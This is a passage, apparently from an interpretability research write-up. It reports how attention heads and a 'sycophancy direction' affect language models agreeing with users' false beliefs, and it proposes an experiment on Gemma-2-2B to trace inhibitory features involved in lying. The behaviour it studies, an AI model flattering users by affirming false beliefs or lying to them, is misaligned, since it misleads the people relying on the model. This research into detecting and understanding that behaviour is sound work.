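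The shared heads may also reduce agreement through competition instead of inhibition, by raising the logits for disagreeing and leaving those for agreeing unchanged. In models with 70 billion parameters, ablating these heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because other components have the same effect. But removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream made Llama 3.3 70B agree with false beliefs 27 percentage points more often.

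No published study appears to have traced an inhibitory edge between features in a case of lying and then tested it on prompts that weren't used to find it. Gemma-2-2B would be a practical model to start with because it has open transcoders and a known set of heads. Researchers could draw graphs for half of the prompts on which it resists a false belief and pick out the features with negative edges onto agreement. If the suppression is real and general, ablating those features on the other half should make the model agree more often than ablating random active features with equally large outputs.
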